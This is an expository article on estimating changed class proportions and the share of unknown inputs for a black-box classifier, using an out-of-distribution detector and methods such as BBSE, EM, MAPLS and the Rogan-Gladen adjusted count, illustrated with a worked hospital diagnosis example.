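# Correcting a classifier under distribution shift with an out-of-distribution detector used as a black box

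## The setting: changed class frequencies and unknown inputs

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a scan or a set of blood results, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and those probabilities depend partly on how common each class was in the training data. If the classes become more or less common once the classifier is in use, its probabilities will be systematically wrong. The classifier may also receive inputs that belong to no class on the list, and it will still spread its probabilities over the list because they have to sum to one.

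An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how likely an input is to come from one of the classifier's listed classes. A small family of methods uses the outputs of the classifier and the detector to estimate how the class frequencies have changed and what share of inputs belongs to none of the listed classes. These methods then adjust the classifier's probabilities by arithmetic, without changing either model.

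### A diagnostic example

Take a classifier that tells two diseases, A and B, apart. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of each, so the class proportions in the training data are $c = (0.5, 0.5)$. A hospital then uses it in a season when B is going round. Among patients who have one of the two diseases, 10% have A and 90% have B, so $\pi = (0.1, 0.9)$. On top of that, 20% of all patients have a third disease that the training data did not contain. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 have A, 720 have B and 200 have the new disease. (These are made-up figures that keep the arithmetic short.)

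The *source* is the data on which the developers trained and validated the classifier, and the *target* is the unlabelled data that arrive in deployment. A and B are the *known classes*, of which there are $K$ in general. Inputs from known classes are *in-distribution* (ID). The patients with the third disease are *unknown inputs*, or *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs. The *known share*, $\rho_t$, is the fraction of target inputs that belong to known classes, which is 0.8 in this example. Work on this problem uses "out-of-distribution" only for inputs from no known class, but according to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some authors also apply the term to familiar classes in an unfamiliar style or context.

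*Label shift* means that class frequencies change between source and target while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. That is, $p_s(y) \neq p_t(y)$ but $p_s(x \mid y) = p_t(x \mid y)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is its class, and the subscripts $s$ and $t$ stand for source and target. For example, disease A may become rarer while patients who have it look the same as in the training data. Label shift is often a reasonable assumption when the class causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Zhang, Batista and Salil S. (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give further examples: diagnoses vary from place to place, fraudsters change their habits, and the topics of social media posts follow the news. A new scanner that makes every image darker would break the assumption. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) study this wider range of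 changes in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*.

*Open set label shift* is label shift among the known classes together with unknown inputs in the target. The target data are then a mixture:

$$p_t(x) = \rho_t \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j \, p_s(x \mid y=j) + (1-\rho_t)\, p_t(x \mid \text{unknown}).$$

In the example, the weights are 0.08 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.20 for the new disease. When $\rho_t = 1$, the problem reduces to ordinary label shift. When $K = 1$, it becomes learning from positive and unlabelled data, in which a user has examples of one class and a set of unlabelled inputs. For this case, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, mention ecologists who have confirmed sightings of a species and records from a wider region where it may or may not occur. Their example with several known classes is a face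 recognition system at a secure door, which must also handle visitors and intruders.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) named the problem in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, using the arrival of COVID-19 among familiar diseases as their motivating example. Existing label shift methods could correct for changed class frequencies, but they failed when a new class appeared. Work on open set domain adaptation allowed for new classes and almost any change in the old ones. It relied on heuristics, because no method can have a guarantee without assumptions about the change. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton kept the label shift assumption for the known classes and added one new class, which made the problem precise enough to ask when it has a unique solution. Their method still trains a new model to tell source data from target data. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set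 Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, used an existing detector instead. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already described a large number of detection methods and dated the term "OOD detection" to 2017.

### What a detector outputs

Most detectors compute a raw score $S(x)$ and compare it with a *threshold* $\eta$. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the standard rule, in which the detector accepts the input as known if $S(x) \geq \eta$ and rejects it as unknown otherwise. Almost any quantity that tends to be higher for known inputs can serve as the score. One common choice is the classifier's largest logit, where logits are the raw numbers that the classifier turns into probabilities. Another choice is how close the input is to its nearest neighbours in the training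 data.

An *open-set recogniser* both classifies inputs and detects unknown ones. An early example, OpenMax, from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), outputs probabilities for the $K$ known classes and one extra class, "unknown". According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differed mainly in their benchmark set-up. An open-set recogniser can also supply a separate detector and classifier, since one minus its "unknown" probability serves as a detector score, and dividing the other $K$ probabilities by their sum gives an ordinary classifier.

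A largest logit of 7 means nothing by itself, since another network may produce logits around 20. The methods below need a *detector output* $h(x)$ between 0 (unknown) and 1 (known), and there are two usual ways to get one. Logistic rescaling sets

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w S(x) + b)}}$$

and fits the numbers $w$ and $b$ on a sample of known inputs and a sample that stands in for unknown ones. With $w = 1$ and $b = -5$, a score of 7 becomes 0.88, a score of 5 becomes 0.5 and a score of 3 becomes 0.12. Thresholding sets $h(x) = 1$ for every score above the threshold and 0 for the rest. A simple rule puts the threshold midway between the median score of the known sample and the median score of the stand-in sample. Thresholding throws away the difference between a clear case and a borderline one, though this turns out to matter less for counting than one might expect.

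The *acceptance rates* are the detector's average outputs on known inputs, $\mu_1$, and on unknown inputs, $\mu_0$. For a detector with a threshold, they are the fractions of each that it accepts. The hospital's detector has a threshold, with $\mu_1 = 0.9$ and $\mu_0 = 0.1$. It accepts 90% of patients with A, 90% of patients with B, and 10% of patients with the new disease. The equal rates for A and B are convenient because $\mu_1$ then does not change when the mix of A and B changes.

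A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities equal the true frequencies, which can mean two things. Calibration given the input requires that $h(x)$ be the true chance of a known disease among patients with exactly the results $x$. Calibration given the output requires only that, among all patients who get the output 0.7, 70% have a known disease. A detector that outputs 0.8 for every patient in the hospital is calibrated given its output, because 80% of them have a known disease, but it is useless. The example's detector is calibrated in neither sense, because its zeros and ones, read as probabilities, express certainty and are wrong for 100 patients in 1,000.

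Calibration also holds only for a particular population. Suppose someone fits the logistic curve on 9,000 known inputs and 1,000 stand-ins. The fitted outputs then average 0.9 over that sample, so the probabilities are based on 90% of inputs being known, whatever the hospital's real proportion is. This 90% is the *source known share*, $\rho_s$. It need not describe any real population, and it often depends only on the sizes of the two data files.

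### What the user has, and what the user may touch

Treating a model as a *black box* means that the user submits inputs and reads outputs, with no access to weights, internal activations or gradients. The detector's builder may well have used the classifier's internals (many detectors work on activations), but the user does not need them. "Without retraining", a phrase from Ye and colleagues, means that the user does not update or fine-tune either model. It also excludes the step in which Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton train a fresh model on source and target data. The user may still do any arithmetic on the outputs, which here includes fitting a few numbers such as $w$ and $b$.

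This is a realistic position for a hospital that has bought a diagnostic product. It also limits what any correction can achieve. If two patients get the same classifier output and the same detector output, they get the same corrected probabilities, even if a radiologist could easily tell their cases apart.

The user always has two samples and sometimes a third. Labelled source data, ideally held out from training, supply $c$ and $\mu_1$. Unlabelled target data show what the two models output in deployment. A *reference set*, a sample that stands in for the unknown inputs, supplies $\mu_0$. The reference set is hard to obtain because the unknown inputs may be, for example, cases of a disease that nobody has yet described. People use some other dataset in its place, and *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) contains evidence that a detector's performance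 can vary significantly with the dataset chosen for tuning it. Doing without a reference set requires other assumptions, because the target data alone do not determine the known share.

### Flagging, counting and correcting

*Flagging* is deciding whether a particular patient has an unknown disease, *counting* is estimating how many patients do, and *correcting* is changing the probabilities that the classifier gives to every patient. The example shows that a detector can be good at flagging without solving the other two problems.

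The detector wrongly rejects 10% of the 800 patients with known diseases, which makes 80, and rightly rejects 90% of the 200 with the new disease, which makes 180. It therefore rejects 260 patients, or 26%, when 20% are unknown. An administrator who reads the rejection rate as the share of new cases overstates it by nearly a third. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the true share:

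| True unknown share | Known inputs rejected per 1,000 | Unknown inputs rejected per 1,000 | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 5% | 95 | 45 | 14% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 26% |
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 720 | 74% |

Even with no new disease, the detector would flag 10% of patients as having one. The count is correct only when the true share is 50%, because 50 false alarms then cancel 50 misses. The same kind of bias affects *classify and count* in general, the method of estimating a class's share by adding up a classifier's decisions. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) includes the formula for the only share at which the method is unbiased, $(1-p^-)/(2-p^+-p^-)$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the fractions of positives and negatives that the classifier gets right. With "unknown" as the positive class, both are 0.9 and the formula gives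 0.5. Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. Another threshold might make the errors cancel at 20%, but finding it requires already knowing the share, and it would be wrong again when the share changes.

The usual detector metrics do not measure any of this. *Epistemic Deep Learning* names the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) as one of the two common metrics. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn known input scores higher than a randomly drawn unknown one, with ties counting half. The hospital's detector has an AUROC of 0.9 whether the new disease affects 1% of patients or 60%. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores are positive, squaring them does not change AUROC, but it can greatly change their averages, which are needed to count unknown inputs.

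A detector can also get the count right while flagging many of the wrong patients. Suppose it rejects 150 of the 800 known patients and 50 of the 200 unknown ones. The total of 200 rejections matches the number of unknown patients, although three of every four flags are false. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that misclassifications can cancel out in a count, and that a counting method need not label individuals at all. For this reason, counting has its own research field, called *quantification* or, in *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), "learning to quantify". A short formula from that field corrects the 26% once the acceptance rates are available.

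Ye's thesis, *Label Shift Problem for Image Classification Tasks*, which includes the open-set method, separates detecting label shift, estimating it and correcting for it. Detecting label shift means finding out whether the class frequencies have changed in the whole population, not flagging individual patients. Estimation gives $\pi$ and $\rho_t$, and the correction then applies them to every patient, including those whom no detector would flag.

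If the classifier gives a patient with disease A or B a probability of 0.8 for A, its odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. Those odds are based on A and B being equally common, but in the hospital B is nine times as common. If the classifier's probabilities were right for the source, the odds fall to 4 to 9 and the probability of A to 0.31, so B is now the more likely diagnosis. Flagging patients does not correct this error. If the hospital sets aside all 260 patients whom the detector rejects, the other 740 include 20 with the new disease, 72 with A and 648 with B. B is still nine times as common as A, and the classifier's probabilities are still based on equal numbers.

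## Correcting a classifier when only the known classes change in frequency

The calculation that turned odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 4 to 9 works for any number of classes. Leave the third disease out for now, so that every patient has A or B and $\rho_t = 1$. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of class $j$ for an input $x$, first in the source and then in the target:

$$p_s(y=j \mid x) = \frac{c_j \, p_s(x \mid y=j)}{p_s(x)}, \qquad p_t(y=j \mid x) = \frac{\pi_j \, p_t(x \mid y=j)}{p_t(x)}.$$

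Under label shift $p_s(x \mid y=j)$ and $p_t(x \mid y=j)$ are equal, so dividing the second equation by the first cancels them. The target probability is then the source probability times $\pi_j/c_j$, times a factor $p_s(x)/p_t(x)$ that is the same for every class. Nobody has to compute that factor, because the probabilities must sum to one. Writing $f(x)_j$ for the source probability, the corrected probability is

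$$g(x)_j = \frac{(\pi_j/c_j)\, f(x)_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} (\pi_l/c_l)\, f(x)_l}.$$

For one patient, the classifier outputs $f(x) = (0.6, 0.4)$. The rule multiplies the first number by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and the second by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, which gives 0.12 and 0.72. Dividing both by their sum, 0.84, gives $(0.14, 0.86)$, so the more likely diagnosis changes from A to B.

The derivation treats $f(x)_j$ as the true source probability of class $j$ given $x$, which no real classifier outputs exactly. It is enough for the classifier to be calibrated, meaning that $f(x)_j$ is the true source probability of class $j$ given the output $f(x)$. Under label shift, the distribution of the classifier's outputs within each class also stays the same, so the same steps work with $f(x)$ in place of $x$. Without calibration, the rule gives wrong probabilities even when $\pi$ is exactly right. Suppose the classifier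 is overconfident, and only 75% of the source patients with output $(0.9, 0.1)$ have A. The rule changes 0.9 to 0.5, but the true chance of A among hospital patients with that output is 0.25.

### Estimating the proportions from the classifier's decisions

The hospital has no labels from which to count $\pi$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which needs only the classifier's decisions, meaning the class to which it gives the highest probability. Let $C_{ij}$ be the fraction of source inputs from class $j$ that the classifier labels $i$. These fractions form the *confusion matrix*. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of target inputs that the classifier labels $i$. The classifier is fixed and the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, so it makes the same mistakes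 at the same rates, and

$$q = C\pi.$$

Suppose the hospital's classifier labels 75% of patients with A correctly and 25% of them as B, and the reverse for patients with B. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.70 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hospital observes the left-hand side and can compute the matrix from labelled source data. Since the two proportions sum to one, the first row becomes $0.30 = 0.25 + 0.5\,\pi_A$, which gives $\pi_A = 0.10$, whereas simply counting the classifier's predictions would have given 0.30.

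The system has a unique solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible, which the user can check on source data before deployment. If the classifier labelled 60% of patients as A whichever disease they had, $q$ would be $(0.6, 0.4)$ for every possible $\pi$. Lipton and colleagues also require every target class to have examples in the source, a condition that unknown inputs violate. They credit the basic estimator to epidemiology, where it dates from 1966, and add guarantees for modern classifiers.

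In the example, solving for $\pi_A$ means dividing by $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, so every error in $q$ doubles. With 1,000 patients, $q_A$ has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points and the estimate of $\pi_A$ one of about 3. A classifier that was right 55% of the time would multiply the error by ten. The general error bound has the same structure. It concerns the ratios $w_j = \pi_j/c_j$, which the reweighting rule uses directly, and with high probability

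$$\|\hat{w} - w\|^2 \leq \frac{\text{constant}}{\sigma^2} \left( \frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{K \log m}{m} \right),$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of source and target inputs. The number $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value (the paper has "eigenvalue") of the matrix whose entries are the joint source frequencies of each label and each true class. In the hospital $\sigma$ is 0.25. It would be 0.5 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one.

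The bound is useful for predicting how the error scales, but much less useful for estimating its size. The proof gives a constant of 80, so with 20,000 source patients and 1,000 target patients, the bound on the squared error is about 20. The actual squared error in this example is typically below 0.01.

An unconstrained solution can also give impossible proportions. If the classifier labels only 22 of 100 patients as A, the estimate of $\pi_A$ is $-0.06$. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps such negative values because clipping them would bias the estimator that its method for streams of data depends on. A hospital that wants to correct probabilities has to clip negative estimates or use another method.

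BBSE can estimate $\pi$ without a calibrated classifier, but the reweighting rule needs a calibrated one to use the estimate. Lipton and colleagues avoid this requirement by retraining the classifier on the source data, weighted by the ratios $w$. Someone who has only a black box cannot do this.

### Estimating the proportions by maximum likelihood

A decision throws away information, since outputs of $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.99, 0.01)$ both count as one patient with A. Maximum likelihood uses the full probabilities. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of $N$ target inputs is

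$$\ell(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\pi_j}{c_j} f(x_i)_j.$$

The usual way to maximise it comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved variables, which here are the patients' true classes. Correcting the outputs requires $\pi$, and averaging correct outputs over all patients would give $\pi$, so the algorithm alternates between the two. It starts from $\pi^{(0)} = c$ and repeats

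$$\text{E-step:} \quad g_{ij} = \frac{(\pi_j^{(t)}/c_j)\, f(x_i)_j}{\sum_l (\pi_l^{(t)}/c_l)\, f(x_i)_l}, \qquad \text{M-step:} \quad \pi_j^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{ij}.$$

The E-step is the reweighting rule with the current guess, so the corrected probabilities come out along with the estimate.

Suppose the hospital's classifier is calibrated on the source and outputs only $(0.75, 0.25)$, when it decides for A, and $(0.25, 0.75)$, when it decides for B. If it decides for A on 30% of target patients, the estimate of $\pi_A$ goes from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.33, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.21 in the first five rounds, and it settles at 0.10. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their simulations, but convergence is slow when the classifier is weak.

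They warned that EM might stop at a local maximum. But Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the negative log-likelihood is convex, because each term of $\ell$ is the logarithm of a linear function of $\pi$. Every local maximum of $\ell$ is therefore a global one.

The maximum might still not be at the true class proportions. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, proved that the estimate converges to the true proportions as the target sample grows, under two conditions. The first is *canonical calibration*, which means that among source inputs with output vector $v$, the fraction from each class $j$ is $v_j$. Calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough. The second is that the $K$ classes' output distributions are linearly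 independent. For a calibrated classifier, this is equivalent to having an invertible *soft* confusion matrix, which averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its decisions.

EM's estimate depends heavily on calibration. If the same classifier makes the same decisions but outputs $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, EM now converges to $\pi_A = 0.25$, because it solves $0.30 = 0.1 + 0.8\,\pi_A$, while BBSE still gives 0.10. For a similar two-class example, Garg and colleagues give a formula in which the error is proportional both to the miscalibration and to the distance of the true proportions from an even split, so calibration errors do the most harm when the correction is most needed.

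The simulations of Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on artificial two-class data. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then drew test sets of 1,000 cases with different shares of the first class. These are averages over ten runs:

| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true share |
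|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Correcting the classifier with EM's estimate gives most of the accuracy that the true share would give, even where the estimate is several points off. The estimates in the confusion-matrix column look hardly better than plain counting, which would give 18% for the first class when its true share is 10% and the classifier is 90% accurate on both classes. A likely reason is that Saerens and colleagues computed the matrix on the training set, where a network makes fewer mistakes than on new data. Computing it on held-out source data would avoid the problem.

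Garg and colleagues report that Alexandari and colleagues found EM worse than BBSE on the raw outputs of modern neural networks, but clearly better after *bias-corrected temperature scaling*. This method divides all the logits by one number and adds a constant for each class. It fits these values on held-out source data. It needs only outputs from the classifier, so a black-box user can apply it to the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities.

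Garg and colleagues then traced EM's advantage to finer calibration. BBSE is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with a very coarse calibration, in which every input that gets the same decision also gets the same probabilities. The classifier with only two outputs was calibrated this way, which is why EM and BBSE agreed on it. When both methods used this coarse calibration, they performed about equally well. With a finer calibration, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. A hospital should therefore prefer EM if it has enough held-out source data to calibrate its classifier, but it has a reason to stay with BBSE if it doubts its calibration.

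### Adding a prior

With hundreds of classes, some of them rare in the source, both methods become unstable. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2024), in *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, stabilise EM with a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over vectors of proportions with density proportional to $\prod_j \pi_j^{\alpha_j - 1}$. Their algorithm, MAPLS (maximum a posteriori label shift), finds the most probable $\pi$ given the prior and the data. It keeps the E-step and changes the M-step to

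$$\pi_j^{(t+1)} = \frac{\sum_{i} g_{ij} + \alpha_j - 1}{N + \sum_{l} (\alpha_l - 1)} = \lambda \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_{ij} + (1-\lambda)\, \frac{\alpha_j - 1}{\sum_l (\alpha_l - 1)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N}{N + \sum_l (\alpha_l - 1)}.$$

The prior has the same effect as adding $\alpha_j - 1$ patients with a confirmed diagnosis of class $j$. If every $\alpha_j$ is greater than 1, the objective is strictly convex, so the solution is unique and the algorithm converges to it. When the $\alpha_j$ are all equal, the prior pulls the estimate towards equal proportions.

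The pull is stronger than you would expect from $\lambda$. Suppose 50 imaginary patients with each disease are added to the hospital's 1,000 real ones, and the classifier is the one with two outputs. Then $\lambda = 0.91$, and averaging 0.10 and 0.50 with weights 0.91 and 0.09 would give 0.14. But the algorithm settles at 0.24 because it applies the pull in every round. An imaginary patient has more influence than a real one because its diagnosis is certain, while the real patient has only the classifier's uncertain output.

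$\lambda$ must therefore be chosen carefully. Ye and colleagues compute it with a heuristic from the source proportions and a first maximum likelihood estimate. The heuristic gives the prior more weight when the estimated shift is large, when the first estimate is nearly uniform and when the source classes are very unequal. They fixed its two settings for experiments on datasets with 100 or more classes. For the hospital, the same formula gives $\lambda \approx 0.32$ and an estimate of $\pi_A$ near 0.46, which would undo nearly all of the correction.

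MAPLS can improve accuracy on the problems it was designed for. One classifier was trained on ImageNet-LT, a version of the ImageNet photo collection in which a few classes have most of the images. On a test set with the opposite imbalance, at a ratio of 25 to 1, its accuracy was 26.6% without adjustment, 38.3% with EM, 37.9% with soft BBSE and 41.3% with MAPLS. When the classes in the test set ranked in the same order of frequency as in the training data, no correction improved accuracy, which was 62.6% without adjustment, 60.7% with MAPLS and 59.1% with EM. Across the CIFAR100 settings, MAPLS had the lowest estimation error only about half the time.

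Ye and colleagues also drew samples from the posterior distribution of $\pi$ and averaged the corrections, with similar accuracy. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) extends the Dirichlet approach to streaming data. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) places a prior on the confusion matrix as well as on $\pi$ and infers both jointly. The method never inverts the matrix, so it cannot produce negative proportions. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes, the posterior for those classes stays wide.

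*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) adds a graph that links similar classes, such as cars and buses, using text or image embeddings. The prior favours similar log-proportions for linked classes and smooths the columns of the confusion matrix over the same graph, so the estimates for a rare class also use data from its neighbours. The variance of each estimated proportion is at most a constant divided by $\lambda_2 N$. Here $N$ is the total number of source and target examples, and $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the graph is. A wrong graph introduces a bias that shrinks as $1/N$.

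Smoothing the confusion matrix is easy to justify, because a classifier tends to confuse similar classes in similar ways. The assumption that similar classes have similar frequencies seems weaker. If A and B had similar symptoms, the graph would link them, and the prior would pull their proportions together even in a season when one is nine times as common as the other.

### What fails when unknown inputs enter

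Now bring back the third disease, so that $\rho_t = 0.8$. The classifier still labels each of the new patients A or B. Let $u_i$ be the fraction of unknown inputs that it labels $i$. The observed label frequencies become

$$q = \rho_t\, C\pi + (1-\rho_t)\, u.$$

BBSE still solves $C\hat{\pi} = q$, and its estimate is therefore

$$\hat{\pi} = \rho_t\, \pi + (1-\rho_t)\, C^{-1}u.$$

The second term causes an error of $(1-\rho_t)(C^{-1}u - \pi)$ in the estimated class proportions. This error is zero only if $u = C\pi$, meaning that the classifier happens to split the unknown inputs in the same proportions as the known ones. The output doesn't reveal the error, because the columns of $C$ sum to one and so $\hat{\pi}$ still sums to one.

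Suppose the new disease looks more like A, and the classifier labels 70% of its patients as A. Then $q_A = 0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.38$, and BBSE gives $\hat{\pi}_A = (0.38 - 0.25)/0.5 = 0.26$ when the truth is 0.10. In effect, it has counted the new patients as 90% A and 10% B. The table shows what other splits would do, including to the patient whose output is $(0.8, 0.2)$ and whose correct probability of A is 0.31, provided the patient has A or B:

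| Unknown inputs that the classifier labels A | All patients that it labels A | BBSE estimate of $\pi_A$ | Corrected probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | −0.02 | 0 after clipping |
| 30% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 34% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 38% | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 44% | 0.38 | 0.71 |

At 70% the corrected diagnosis is A again, although B is more than twice as likely.

EM has the same weakness. Its E-step gives every patient probabilities that sum to one over the known classes, so each patient with the new disease adds one to the combined count of A and B. EM reaches the same 0.26 with the calibrated two-output classifier. More data do not reduce the error, and a Bayesian interval will narrow around the wrong value. Tests for label shift fail too. Lipton and colleagues' test compares how often the classifier assigns each label in the source and in the target. If A and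 B had stayed equally common, the new disease would still raise the share of patients labelled A from 50% to 54%, and with enough patients the test would report a shift between A and B that had not happened.

The problem cannot be detected from the label counts either. If the classifier labels 38% of a hospital's patients A, the hospital may have 26% A, 74% B and no new disease, or the mixture described above. The classifier's full probabilities might look odd for some unknown inputs, but Liu and colleagues note that even the full target data do not identify the proportions without further assumptions.

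One remedy is to drop the patients whom the detector rejects and run BBSE on the rest. Only 20 of the 740 accepted patients have the new disease. If acceptance is unrelated to the classifier's label within each disease, the estimate improves from 0.26 to 0.12. That condition often fails. For example, a detector that scores inputs by the classifier's largest logit tends to reject borderline cases, so the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the accepted inputs than $C$ implies. Computing $C$ only on source inputs that the detector accepts fixes this. The 20 accepted patients with the new disease are still in the estimate, and their number grows with the share of patients who have it.

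To remove the error entirely, the hospital would have to subtract $(1-\rho_t)u$ from $q$ before solving, or give the EM algorithm an extra class for unknown inputs, as Ye and colleagues do in their open-set method. Subtracting the term would require knowing $\rho_t$, the share of inputs from known classes, which the hospital cannot get from the classifier's decisions alone.

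## Estimating the known share from the detector's acceptance rates

The detector can supply this share, even though its raw rejection rate gives the wrong answer. Let $\rho'$ be the detector's average output over all target inputs. For a detector with a threshold, this is the fraction of inputs that it accepts. A share $\rho_t$ of these inputs is known and averages $\mu_1$, and the rest average $\mu_0$, so

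$$\rho' = \rho_t\,\mu_1 + (1-\rho_t)\,\mu_0.$$

Solving for $\rho_t$ gives the *linear correction*:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\rho' - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}.$$

$\rho'$ would equal $\mu_0$ if every input were unknown and $\mu_1$ if every input were known. The formula gives the position of $\rho'$ as a fraction of the distance from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$. The hospital's detector accepts 740 of 1,000 patients, so the known share is $(0.74 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.80$, the true value. The formula also recovers the true unknown shares of 0%, 5%, 50% and 80% from the other rejection rates in the earlier table (10%, 14%, 50% and 74%).

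### The same formula in epidemiology and quantification

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wanted to know how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes, and they showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write the formula as

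$$\hat\rho = \frac{\hat\rho^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1},$$

where $\hat\rho^*$ is the observed share of positive tests. The sensitivity $\alpha$ is the chance that the test is positive for someone with the disease, and the specificity $\beta$ is the chance that it is negative for someone without it. If "known" plays the part of the disease and acceptance the part of a positive test, then $\alpha = \mu_1$ and $\beta = 1 - \mu_0$, and the two formulas are identical.

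In machine learning, the formula is called *adjusted count*. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, derived it for tasks such as estimating how many news articles each month are about terrorism. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* points out that he was not the first to derive it. The method subtracts the false positives expected if every item were negative, then divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the hospital, that gives $(740 - 100)/0.8 = 800$ patients with a known disease.

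Forman also explains why averaging a detector's calibrated probabilities does not replace the correction. Those probabilities depend on the population used to calibrate them. Suppose the hospital's detector was calibrated on equal numbers of known and unknown inputs. In that sample, 90% of accepted inputs and 10% of rejected ones are known, so the calibrated outputs are 0.9 and 0.1. Among the hospital's patients, these outputs average $0.74 \times 0.9 + 0.26 \times 0.1 = 0.692$, which gives an estimate that 69% of patients have a known disease. The linear correction still works with these outputs. They average 0.82 on known inputs and 0.18 on unknown ones, so the corrected estimate is $(0.692 - 0.18)/(0.82 - 0.18) = 0.80$.

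Forman tested the adjusted count on 21 text classification tasks. In one experiment, 20% of the test documents were positive and the composition of the training set varied. With only 10 positive training examples, both the plain count and the adjusted count were too low, and adding negative examples made both counts worse. With more positive examples, the adjusted count converged to 20%, but the plain count did not. The adjusted count probably did poorly at first because 10 examples give a very rough estimate of the true positive rate. A hospital that estimated $\mu_1$ from 10 patients would have the same problem.

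A third method did well even with 10 positives. It compares whole distributions of scores, whereas the adjusted count uses only the fraction above a threshold. Forman collected the classifier's scores on positive and on negative training examples by cross-validation, so that no model scored an example it was trained on. For every share of positives from 0% to 100%, in steps of half a percentage point, the method mixes the two distributions in that proportion and compares the mixture with the scores on the test set. The best-fitting share is the estimate. A user whose detector gives raw scores could do the same with source inputs and a reference set.

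### What the correction assumes

Ye and colleagues use the linear correction in their open-set method, and their Theorem 4.4 gives conditions under which it finds the true known share:

- The known classes meet the label shift assumption.
- The reference set has the same distribution as the target's unknown inputs.
- $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ differ.
- Either the detector has the same average output on every known class, or the class proportions have not changed ($\pi = c$).

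The last condition is there because the user measures $\mu_1$ on source data. Let $a_j$ be the detector's average output on class $j$. The source average is $\sum_j c_j a_j$, but the formula needs the average over known inputs in the target, $\sum_j \pi_j a_j$. The two are equal if all the $a_j$ are equal or if $\pi = c$. They can also be equal if the changes in class frequency happen to cancel.

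The theorem also assumes that the classifier outputs true class probabilities, but the proof never uses the classifier. The detector does not need to be calibrated.

The detector does not need to be accurate either. Suppose it accepts 60% of known inputs and 50% of unknown ones, which makes it nearly useless for flagging patients. It accepts $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 58\%$ of the hospital's patients, and the estimate $(0.58 - 0.50)/0.10$ is again 0.80. Even a detector that accepts unknown inputs more often than known ones works, because the numerator and the denominator are then both negative. Forman makes the same observation about classifiers. A weak detector does amplify sampling error, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies every error in $\rho'$ by ten.

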